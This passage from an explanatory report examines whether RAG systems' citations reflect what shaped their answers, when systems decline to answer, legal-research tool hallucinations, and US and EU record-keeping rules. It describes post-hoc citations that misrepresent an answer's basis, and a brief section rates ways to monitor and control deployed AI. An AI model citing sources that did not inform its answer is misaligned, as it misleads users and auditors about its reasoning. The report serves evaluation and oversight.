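| Without the label | 250 mg once daily | Protocol | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 |
| Without the protocol | 500 mg once daily | Label | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.32 |
| Without the guideline | 250 mg once daily | Label | 0 |

The doctor sees only a link to the label, but the answer depended on a protocol that the model didn't cite. Without the protocol, the model can't interpret a table, so it picks the wrong row and doubles the dose. Removing the label doesn't change the dose.

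The example also shows two problems with the formula. First, the label's score of 0.20 comes entirely from the change of citation, which is unavoidable because the model can't cite a document that has been removed. Since 0.20 is also the median, ProvenAI would mark the citation as "used" unless its fixed minimum were above 0.20. Second, the formula measures changes in wording rather than meaning. Doubling the dose gives a Δa of only 0.4, whereas replacing "Yes" with "Both were American" gives 1, even if both answer the question in the same way.

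Faizan and Alharthi report how much the retrieved documents influenced the answer to one question, whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the right two articles. Of the ten retrieved documents, one was cited and influential, one was cited but scored low for influence, and seven were influential but uncited. The researchers suggest that articles about other American filmmakers may have made the answer more stable.

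Another explanation is that the small model's wording is unstable. The average influence score was 0.97 out of a possible 1, so no document can have scored below about 0.65. Removing even the supposedly weak citation changed the output a great deal. If removing almost any document rewrites almost the whole answer, the score may reflect the model's sensitivity to any change in the prompt. Replacing a document with one on an unrelated subject would help to separate this sensitivity from the document's own influence.

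The researchers did not run the removal test on the full set of questions because it requires 11 runs per question, or more than 81,000 in total. They therefore can't say how often the documents an answer cites differ from the ones that influenced it.

Removing documents one at a time also misses the influence of information that appears in more than one document. If the label had kept its column heading, the model could have found the right dose in either the label or the protocol. Removing either one would leave the answer unchanged, so neither would appear to influence it, even though the model would have to guess if both were missing. Hospitals often repeat the same rule in several documents, so this would happen regularly. With ten documents, testing every pair as well would add 45 runs. Faizan and Alharthi point to ContextCite, an earlier method that removes random combinations of passages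 and estimates how much each contributes, but it needs the probabilities that their software didn't provide.

### Four measures for auditing a research report

In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for the reports that research agents write. They consider a report auditable if checking it takes far less effort than producing it. The agent would record its sources, reasoning steps and claims in a graph whose links show, for example, that a source supports or contradicts a claim. Four measures would describe how easy the report is to audit. The last column gives results for an invented report.

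| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to sources, out of all claims | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source entails the claim, out of all citations | 9 of 12, or 75% |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the system reports, out of all such conflicts | 2 of 5, or 40% |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to check a claim | 2, 3 and 7 minutes, or 4 on average |

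Provenance coverage is the easiest to automate, because a program can count the paths once the graph exists. But a complete path doesn't establish that the source supports the claim. Rasheed and colleagues argue that ordinary logs are inadequate because they record what an agent did and not why. If the model writes the reasoning steps itself, however, it could post-rationalize them as it can a citation, and the graph would then contain a path that the model never followed.

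A program can also calculate provenance soundness, but the calculation is subject to all the errors of the model used as a checker. Rasheed and colleagues rightly reject similarity scores for this purpose, because two very similar passages can contradict each other. The similarity check on the reactor's safety report had the same weakness. Rasheed and colleagues write that formal verification would prove entailment, but their own illustration uses scores from a language model, and someone has to choose what score counts as support.

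Contradiction transparency is harder to measure because the calculation requires a complete list of conflicts, such as two editions of a label with different doses. If a program finds only two of the five conflicts in the example and the report mentions both, the score is 100% instead of 40%, so a poor search makes the report look better. Experts could plant known conflicts in a test collection and count how many the system reports.

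Measuring audit effort requires timing people as they check claims, although Rasheed and colleagues suggest automatically counting the steps and sources behind each claim instead. But Gemini's sentences in the Stanford experiment were slow to check despite having few citations, and a single long page can take more work to check than three short quotations.

The proposal includes no experiment. Its illustration compares an opaque system with a transparent one that scores a perfect 1.0 on coverage, soundness and contradiction transparency, but the researchers constructed both examples. None of the proposal's four measures tests whether a cited source influenced the report.

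### When support is enough

One can argue that a citation only has to tell the reader where to check a claim and doesn't have to explain how the system produced it. A doctor who wants to know whether 250 mg is the right dose can open the 2025 label and read the table on page 14. If the label applies to the patient and gives that dose, it makes no difference whether the model took the figure from the label, the protocol or its parameters. On this view, even a post-hoc citation is good enough if it supports the sentence.

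This argument is strong when the answer is a single fact that the reader checks. It is weaker when the reader doesn't open the source and assumes the answer came from it, as many doctors who use OpenEvidence apparently do. Such a reader may trust a guess from the model's parameters as if it were the label's advice.

Support is also not enough when the system recommends a decision. Suppose a bank's model escalates an alert mainly because of the customer's country of birth but cites a real series of large cash deposits. The analyst can verify that the records support every sentence of the rationale. The customer and the bank's auditors would still want to know that the recommendation would have been the same without the deposits, which only a test of influence can reveal.

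Hospitals also need the cited document to shape the answer, because a main reason for using RAG is that staff can update answers by replacing a document. If the model takes a dose from its parameters, a new edition of the drug label may change the citation but not the dose in the answer. Wallat and colleagues suggest altering the relevant information in a cited document to see how the system responds. A pharmacist could apply this by changing 250 mg to 200 mg in a test copy of the label, making the same change wherever else the dose appears in the corpus, and asking the question again. If the system still answers 250 mg, the hospital can't rely on it to reflect the next revision of the label.

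## Systems that decline to answer

When a system's answers are often unsupported, its operator can try to improve them or have the system withhold the ones that seem least reliable. Withholding also removes some good answers. GopherCite, which Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind presented in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, was an early system that let its operator choose how often to decline.

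### How GopherCite learned to quote and to decline

GopherCite is a version of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. It receives pages from Google Search and writes a short answer followed by a quotation from one of them. While the model writes the quotation, the software allows only wording that occurs in the page, so the model can't misquote it.

The researchers had no suitable training examples, so they prompted Gopher to write tens of thousands of answers with quotations, and paid raters picked out the good ones. A good answer had to be plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and supported (the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true). The team then trained Gopher on these answers.

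Raters also compared pairs of answers and chose the one they preferred. A smaller model learned from about 33,000 pairs to predict the raters' preferences and score any answer. GopherCite generates up to 64 candidate answers per question, and if the best one scores below a set threshold, the user sees "I don't know". The smaller model's score separated good answers from bad ones better than the probability GopherCite had assigned to its answer.

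The best version gave a plausible and supported answer to 80% of short factual questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and to 67% of questions from ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations from Reddit. When the system declined to answer the lowest-scoring third of questions, these figures rose to 90% and 80% for the rest. The samples were small, at 115 and 121 questions, and the initial 80% for Natural Questions has a margin of about 6 points either way.

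### What a declined question costs

The table applies these percentages to 100 questions from each set.

| Questions | System | Good answers | Bad answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers everything | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Natural Questions | Declines a third | 60 | 7 | 33 |
| ELI5 | Answers everything | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| ELI5 | Declines a third | 54 | 13 | 33 |

On Natural Questions, declining to answer prevents 13 bad answers but also loses the operator 20 good ones. GopherCite makes more mistakes on ELI5, where declining prevents 20 bad answers and loses 13 good ones.

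Whether declining to answer is worthwhile depends on how much harm bad answers and unanswered questions do. Suppose a good answer earns 1 point, a bad answer loses c points and an unanswered question loses s points. Per 100 questions in Natural Questions, answering everything scores 80 − 20c, and declining a third scores 60 − 7c − 33s.

| Situation | c | s | Answers everything | Declines a third |
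|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trivia game | 1 | 0 | 60 | 53 |
| A dose the doctor can easily look up | 5 | 0 | −20 | 25 |
| An emergency with no time to look it up | 5 | 2 | −20 | −41 |

If declining to answer does no harm, it is better to decline a third of questions when the harm from a bad answer is more than about 1.5 times the benefit of a good one. In the emergency, both options do more harm than good, so the hospital would do better with another source of advice.

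The same reasoning gives a rule for a single question. If p is the probability that the answer is good, the system should answer when

p > (c − s) / (1 + c).

For the dose that the doctor can look up, p has to exceed 5/6, or 83%, while in the emergency 50% is enough. GopherCite's score is not a probability, so a hospital would first have to measure how often answers with a given score are good. GopherCite also applies one threshold to every question, although a wrong dose does more harm than wrong visiting hours.

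Changing the threshold for answering cannot correct a score that measures the wrong thing. Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract false answers. Raters considered 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were both true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan.

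The quotation rule encourages such answers, because hardly any page states that an energy drink doesn't make wings grow. The same difficulty arises when a doctor asks whether tavoridine reacts with a certain food and the label doesn't mention it. The honest answer is that the label has no information on this, but the system has no sentence to quote as support.

### Testing three legal research tools

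Lawyers, like doctors, need citations, and companies that sell legal research tools have made strong promises about theirs. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "hallucination-free" citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2024) tested its Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The figures below are from the June 2024 preprint; the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the peer-reviewed version in 2025.

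The researchers ran 202 queries on each tool in the spring of 2024. They had publicly registered the queries beforehand so that they couldn't choose them to suit the results. Eighty were general legal questions, including some from bar exams, and 70 concerned law that had changed or that differs between courts. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. Legal experts graded the answers by hand.

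The researchers sorted the answers into three groups. An accurate answer is correct and cites sources that support its key statements. An incomplete answer is either a refusal or a correct answer that leaves key statements uncited. A hallucinated answer contains a false statement or cites a source that doesn't support the claim. This definition of hallucination covers much more than invented cases.

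The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without the incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

GPT-4, which answered without retrieval, hallucinated on 43% of the queries, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

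Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both had an overall hallucination rate of 17%, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers, and nearly half of those were hallucinated. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 17% rate without mentioning that the tool seldom gave a complete answer.

GopherCite's remaining answers improved because it withheld the ones most likely to be bad. Ask Practical Law AI seems to have left questions unanswered more because of its corpus, which contains articles on legal practice by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers but no court decisions or statutes. If none of the articles discusses the decision a lawyer asks about, the tool has nothing to cite.

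The search can also miss relevant material that the articles contain. One bar exam question was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved articles about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the answer depended on negligence law. The low evidence coverage in the medical evaluation by Kim and colleagues showed that a large corpus does not guarantee good evidence.

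### How a real case ends up supporting the wrong claim

A court's opinion contains many statements that the court does not endorse. It summarises each side's arguments, describes the lower court's ruling and may explain an old rule before overturning it. Any of these passages can closely match a lawyer's question.

Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game Second Life. In the cited opinion, the court was only describing an announcement by the game's maker, the defendant. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force and cited the decision that had struck it down.

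Both cases are real. To find the error, a lawyer has to read enough of the opinion to see whose view the passage gives and what the court decided. The lawyer also has to check that no later court has overruled the decision.

Westlaw has long marked overruled cases with a red flag. Magesh and colleagues noticed that its AI tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out flagged cases. If so, the reader sees the outdated rule but not the flagged citation that would have warned them. It would be safer to withhold the rule as well.

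The researchers also looked for the causes of the hallucinations, and a single answer could have more than one. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively. Having the system decline when the search finds little would have prevented few of Westlaw's errors, because the tool often had relevant documents and misread them.

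### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not test Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters complained that the researchers had tested Ask Practical Law AI on case and statute research, which it was not intended for, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the researchers had disputed an executive's claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations in Westlaw's tool without testing it.

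These criticisms of that version were fair, but the researchers had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times, and Thomson Reuters had refused. After the company provided access, the Westlaw tool, which it had recommended, hallucinated about twice as often as the tool it had called unsuitable.

LexisNexis responded that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate and that it had released an improved version in late April, around when the test of its tool ended. It said "hallucination-free" referred to linked citations, which users can open and review, but the Missouri example shows that a linked citation guarantees little.

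Mike Dahn, who was in charge of Westlaw's products, objected that the study included kinds of questions that customers rarely ask. Thomson Reuters reported that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests on typical questions. Magesh and colleagues had written deliberately difficult queries and did not claim to estimate the everyday error rate. Only the vendors know what their customers ask, so outsiders can't easily check the 90% figure.

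In a later article, *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) argued that an answer with an error can still be useful because it directs the lawyer to relevant cases. He wrote that even if errors fell to 1%, lawyers would still have to check every answer. Checking reduces the harm from a bad answer from a misleading court filing to some lost time, so the tool can reasonably answer more often.

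This argument works for lawyers who check the tool's output, but not all of them do. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) counts more than 370 reported instances worldwide of AI-assisted court submissions that contained invented citations or incorrect legal analysis. Magesh and colleagues also point out that checking every statement and citation by hand takes some of the time the tool was meant to save.

### A comparison from 2025

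In July 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested newer products on 200 questions about American law that law firms had supplied. The questions went to three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and a group of lawyers who used no generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

Accuracy ranged from 78% to 81% for the legal tools and was 80% for ChatGPT. The legal tools scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources. The overall score combined accuracy, sources and presentation. The four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

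This comparison does not establish that the products in the Stanford study have improved to this level, because it omits LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and used different questions and grading. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Vals AI acknowledges that at least one participant is its customer.

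The products rarely declined to answer. Midpage and ChatGPT each reported eight times that they couldn't find the right documents, and Alexi did so twice. ChatGPT often answered from its training anyway, and the graders sometimes gave it partial points. Vals AI describes no penalty for a wrong answer beyond the points it fails to earn, so c is effectively zero. Under that scoring, guessing can raise a tool's score but can't lower it, and a firm that chose a product by its score might get one that guesses too often.

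### Declining when the search finds little

*Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) describes a system for tax analysts that can decline to answer before the model generates any text. Its corpus contains 298 public forms, instructions and guides from the US Internal Revenue Service and the tax authorities of California and New York, divided into 10,491 passages.

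The system searches by embedding and computes the cosine similarity between the question and the best passage. If the similarity is below a threshold, the system responds that it lacks enough evidence, and it may show the closest passages. Otherwise, a small language model writes an answer from the passages. The model has instructions to state what the evidence doesn't cover, much as the reactor system inserts gap markers.

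Every paragraph must cite a document, page and passage in a fixed format. A program checks the citations and has the model try again if any are missing or malformed. After several failures, the system declines to answer.

Neither check establishes that the evidence answers the question. Similarity has the same weakness here as in the reactor system. A page about residency in California could score highly for a question about residency in New York, and a correctly formatted citation to it would pass the second check.

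Shanivendra wrote 55 test queries and reports these results from a human review:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cited text fully supports the claim | 94.5% |
| Citations in the required format | 100% |
| Correct decisions to decline | 88% |
| Claims without evidence | 1.8% |
| Usefulness, out of 5 | 4.2 |

The paper doesn't report how many queries the system declined, so readers can't calculate the answer rate or the number of good answers lost. It doesn't give the threshold either. The 94.5% and 1.8% match 52 and 1 out of 55, but the system did not answer all 55 queries. Perhaps the reviewer counted individual claims instead.

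The 88% is also ambiguous. In the results table, it seems to be the share of unanswerable questions that the system declined, which would mean it answered the other 12% without adequate evidence. But in the description of the method, the reviewer judges whether each refusal was appropriate, which would mean 12% of the refusals were unnecessary. An analyst would worry more about unsupported answers than about unnecessary refusals, which would only be an annoyance.

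The citation results are encouraging, but Shanivendra compares the system with ordinary RAG only qualitatively, so the results can't show how much the rules for declining to answer contributed.

### Does retrieved text make models less willing to decline?

A similarity threshold is least useful when a passage is on the right subject but lacks a necessary detail. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) studied how models react to such passages. For example, the question is which disease lovastatin treats, and the expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, an inherited form of high blood fats. The passage mentions only hyperlipidemia, the broader family of diseases.

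The researchers wrote 856 multiple-choice questions of this kind, each with the option "Not enough information to tell". The table shows how often three small open models chose that option on the questions where all the wrong answers were closely related diseases.

| Model | Page names the exact disease | Page names only its family | Page names neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 55.3% | 83.8% |
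| OLMo 2 7B | 7.5% | 18.1% | 45.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 43.3% | 75.0% |

The models were right 84–95% of the time when the exact disease was on the page, but 45–59% of the time when the page named only the disease family and they answered anyway.

The questions in the three groups were about different facts, so Rayeed and colleagues also compared each model's choices with those it had made without any page. A page that named neither the disease nor its family raised the rate of declining by 28.5 points. A page that named only the family raised it by about 15 points, which is 13.8 points less. Retrieved text therefore made these models decline more often overall, but still not often enough when it named only the family.

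In another test, the researchers edited pages that named the exact disease. The models declined 17.4 points less often when the researchers replaced the disease with its family than when they deleted the sentence that named it. Naming the family evidently encouraged the models to guess. Explicitly telling them to decline when the page named only a broad category did not solve the problem, and neither did using a larger model with 14 billion parameters.

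These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, but using larger models may not solve the problem. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), Joren and colleagues found in 2025 that large models tended to answer wrongly instead of declining when their evidence was insufficient, while small models sometimes declined or erred even when it was sufficient. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites a test of small models in which telling them to decline worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

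How a user asks, and what was said earlier in the conversation, can also affect how often a system declines to answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), Gemma declined 31.9 points less often on neutral evidence when an earlier reply in the conversation had confidently stated an answer, while gpt-oss declined 41.3 points more often when the user insisted on a claim. An answer rate measured with neutrally worded test questions may therefore not hold when a doctor asks the system to confirm a diagnosis.

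A system that finds only a disease family could also look up the family's members in an ontology, a structured list of diseases and how they are related. When Rayeed and colleagues supplied the right family, the list of members contained the correct disease 98.5% of the time. But the system usually failed to identify the right family from the page, and even the best version reached a correct answer for only 26.8% of the 410 facts tested. Until that improves, the system could report that lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia and that the source doesn't specify which form, which is more useful to a doctor than a guess or "I don't know".

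## What American and European rules require a system to show

Suppose a hospital's RAG tool recommended last month that a doctor give 500 mg of tavoridine to a patient with a filtration rate of 25, twice the dose on the 2025 label. The patient fell ill, and a pharmacist wants to know what went wrong. The tool showed the doctor a link to the 2021 label, but it keeps no log of its searches, and its maker has since updated the corpus and can't restore last month's version. The pharmacist can't tell whether the 2025 label was missing from the corpus, ranked too low, or reached the model but wasn't used in the answer. Whether the maker was required to keep those records depends on the country and on how its law classifies the tool.

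### When US law exempts software from device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software from the legal definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To be exempt, software that supports clinical decisions has to meet four conditions:

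1. It does not process medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

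A RAG tool that answers doctors' written questions can easily meet the first two conditions. A tool for patients is not exempt, because its users are not health professionals. Independent review is the difficult condition for most clinical RAG tools.

The FDA's guidance on that condition, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces, dates from 6 January 2026, with a minor correction on 29 January. It is not binding, and makers may satisfy the statute in other ways. The FDA recommends that makers state the intended users and patients, list the information the software needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software. With each recommendation it makes, the software should show the doctor the relevant facts about the patient and anything missing. Makers should identify sources such as guidelines by date or version, and put the most useful information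 first to avoid overloading the reader.

For tavoridine, the screen might show which filtration rate, dosing-table row and label edition the system used, and warn if the patient had no recent kidney test. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software gives recommendations that match a prescription drug's current approved label. The 500 mg answer would not fit that example because it came from an old label.

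The guidance also describes tools that fail the review condition. One ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It fails because the doctor can't open the full study reports, and the tool doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient or show the drug label warnings. A medical RAG tool that links only to abstracts might have the same problem. Another failing tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram without disclosing enough about its inputs, training data or the main variables that influenced its advice.

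In its mammogram example, the FDA objects to the tool partly because doctors can't see what influenced its output. This raises a question about post-hoc citations, which a tool finds after it has produced a recommendation. If the "basis" of a recommendation means what shaped it, such a tool might not qualify, though the guidance doesn't discuss this case.

None of these recommendations requires a search log or a copy of last month's corpus. They cover what a doctor can see when making the decision, not what the pharmacist needs to investigate it a month later. The imagined tool could therefore qualify for the exemption even though nobody can reconstruct its answer.

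The exemption also depends on whether the software lets doctors review a recommendation, not on whether they do. This matters if most doctors open a source only when an answer surprises them, as some users of OpenEvidence reportedly do. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but these tests would mainly show that doctors can check a recommendation when asked to.

### Urgent decisions, single answers and generative AI

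The FDA does not consider software exempt from regulation as a medical device if its maker intends it for urgent decisions, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. A sepsis alarm, for example, is still a device. The FDA also says in its guidance that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss something because no alert appeared.

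According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the 2022 guidance treated urgency as a reason for software to fail the condition on recommendations. The new version considers urgency under the condition on independent review instead, with much the same effect. Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as urgent. A tool for routine tavoridine prescriptions might be exempt, while the same software marketed for emergency resuscitation would be a device. A fast response doesn't make a decision urgent, since a doctor may get an answer in five seconds and have all afternoon to check it.

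The FDA's revised guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single answer. In 2022, the agency read the statute as requiring a list of options, which makes little sense for a dose with only one correct value. The agency still says that software giving a specific treatment output doesn't meet the condition on recommendations, but it no longer intends to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should show that only one option is appropriate. In the tavoridine case, the 500 mg answer was not appropriate, so a maker relying on this policy would need to be confident in its software's search.

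The guidance barely covers generative AI. It mentions "AI/ML techniques" as one method a maker might describe, but Covington complains that it doesn't explain how a medical chatbot could meet the conditions. The FDA (2026) issued a separate discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices on 18 August. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper assesses risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm an incorrect output could cause. The agency is also considering whether risks differ between generalist and specialist users, and whether a chatbot may become more directive as a conversation continues.

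The paper also notes that these products can change through their prompts and retrieval strategies as well as their models. In a RAG system, a new ranking rule can change the dose the system gives even if the language model stays the same. But the paper creates no new requirements, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Rick Abramson, director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said the goal is formal guidance. The agency has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

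### A US rule on labels for decision support, and its removal

Another US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), runs the certification programme for electronic health record systems. Hospitals need certified systems for a Medicare programme that affects their payments. Under ONC's HTI-1 rule, new requirements for decision support took effect on 1 January 2025, according to its *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023). Developers of certified systems had to make available "source attributes", or standard facts about a decision support tool.

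HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the attributes for a tool based on published evidence, including the citation, the developer, the funding source and the dates of release and revision. Predictive tools have a longer list, which includes the intended use, target patients, known risks, training data and external validation, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). HTI-1 defines predictive tools broadly, as technology that supports decisions using relationships learned from training or example data, so a language model that recommends a dose would seem to fit.

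The source attributes describe the tool in general. The pharmacist could use them to learn who developed the tavoridine tool and how they tested it, but not which passages it retrieved for this patient. The requirements for predictive tools also covered only those supplied as part of certified software, so they might not apply to a product the hospital bought separately.

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing these requirements, which it called the AI "model card" (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The proposal, known as HTI-5, drew more than 6,400 comments. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements unchanged (TechTarget, *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, 2026).

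ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. It dropped many of its other proposals and removed 14 certification criteria instead of the planned 34, but it eliminated all the source attributes. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that developers of predictive tools also no longer have to meet the risk management requirements. The changes to decision support take effect on 28 December 2026. A requirement to collect users' feedback on evidence-based tools remains.

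ONC's reasoning rests partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the source attributes. That is a fair argument against displaying the attributes to busy doctors but a weaker one for not having them, because a hospital committee may need them only once, when it chooses a product, and an auditor only after an error. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that hospitals will depend more on their contracts for capabilities that certification no longer guarantees. Hospitals can also use those contracts to require a retrieval log, which HTI-1 never required.

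### Logs and human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires logs from AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 6, these include medical devices, and safety components of them, if EU device law requires an outside body to assess the product. That law generally requires outside assessment for software that provides information used in treatment decisions. The tavoridine tool would therefore probably be high-risk in Europe, though it might not count as a device in the United States.

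Annex III of the Act lists further high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage and safety components in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system that shuts a valve to prevent an explosion could qualify, but a document search such as Neutron probably would not, because it doesn't directly protect the plant or the people in it.

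Under the Act, the hospital is a "deployer" (an organisation that uses the system) and the maker is the "provider". The main duties would apply to the tavoridine tool as follows.

| Articles | What the Act requires | Effect on the imagined tool |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime | The maker has to add logging |
| 13 | Instructions cover accuracy, known risks and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs | The hospital learns what the log contains and how to read it |
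| 14 | People can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output | The doctor has to be able to interpret the dose and reject it |
| 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer each keep the logs under their control for at least six months | A log from last month still exists |

Article 12 requires a system to record events relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring the system in use. It doesn't specify that a medical log must contain the retrieved passages, but the better reading is that a RAG log needs them, since the pharmacist can't otherwise identify the outdated label as the risk. A maker might argue that the time of each question and any software errors are enough without the passages.

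The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those systems must log which reference database they searched and the input data that led to a match. The Act has no similar rule requiring medical RAG systems to log the corpus version and the passages behind each answer.

The Act doesn't explicitly require the maker to restore an old corpus, either. It requires the maker to produce technical documentation that includes a description of relevant changes over the system's lifetime, and to keep it for ten years. An entry such as "updated drug labels in March" might satisfy this, but the pharmacist couldn't tell from it whether the tavoridine label was among them.

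The logging and oversight duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Article 111 generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Replacing documents in a corpus can completely change a system's answers, but it is uncertain whether this would count as a change of design.

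### Records at a nuclear power plant

US nuclear plants have had detailed record-keeping rules since 1970. Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations sets quality assurance requirements for equipment that prevents serious accidents or limits their consequences. It applies to power plants such as Diablo Canyon, but not to Idaho State University's small research reactor.

Criterion XVII requires plants to keep enough records to provide evidence of "activities affecting quality". The records include operating logs and the results of inspections, tests and audits. An inspection record must identify the inspector, the type of observation, the result, whether it was acceptable and what the plant did about any deficiency. All records must be identifiable and retrievable. Criterion VI requires plants to control changes to procedures and drawings so that workers use approved versions.

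Suppose an engineer uses a search tool like the imagined one, which keeps no logs or old corpora, to find the procedure for testing a safety pump. If the engineer opens the approved procedure and records its revision number and the test result, the plant may have all the evidence it needs. The missing log matters more if the engineer relies on the tool's summary, because the summary has then influenced an activity affecting quality. The plant would have good reason to keep the summary and the passages it was based on. Appendix B doesn't mention AI, so how it applies to a search is a matter of interpretation.

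The FDA's guidance concerns whether a doctor could have checked the basis for a decision, while an inspection record at a nuclear plant names the person who checked something and records what they found. A hospital could do something similar by having doctors record which edition of the label they opened before prescribing.

### What vendors can log

Many tool makers build on language models that another company runs, so they also depend on that company for records. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) uses documentation from four vendors to rate the readiness of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems while people use them. Fifteen of the 20 have a technical basis in commercial use.

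The top rating requires only that a major provider has the underlying technology in production. It doesn't mean that the resulting records would satisfy an auditor. Ansari assigned the ratings himself. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two.

Ansari finds that none of the four vendors offers cryptographic provenance for retrieval corpora, a mathematical way to prove which documents a system could search at a given time. If the tool maker runs the search on its own computers, the vendor receives only the finished prompt, so the vendor's logs can't show which documents were available. In the tavoridine case, the vendor's log might contain the 2021 label but not the 2025 label, which either ranked too low or was never in the corpus.

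The ratings also assume that the system's operator cooperates. Ansari warns that an operator might misrepresent which model it is running. A maker facing a lawsuit over a wrong dose would have a similar motive to alter its search log, a problem that tamper-evident logs address.

### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log links its entries using hashes, the same kind of short calculated string that the reactor project stored with each passage. If eᵢ is the text of entry i and H is the hash function, each entry gets the hash

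hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Because hᵢ₋₁ is part of the calculation, every hash depends on all the earlier entries. Suppose entry 41 shows that the tool retrieved the 2021 tavoridine label, and someone later changes "2021" to "2025". The hash of entry 41 no longer matches the entry. If the person recalculates it, the hash of entry 42 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so an outsider has to hold a copy of a recent one. For example, the maker could send the latest hash to the hospital each night. The hospital could then detect later changes to entries made before that hash was sent, but not to entries made since. The method also can't detect a search that the software never logged. To help with this, the software could show the doctor a receipt with each answer, giving the log entry's number and hash. If the log later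 has no matching entry, the doctor has evidence that it is incomplete.

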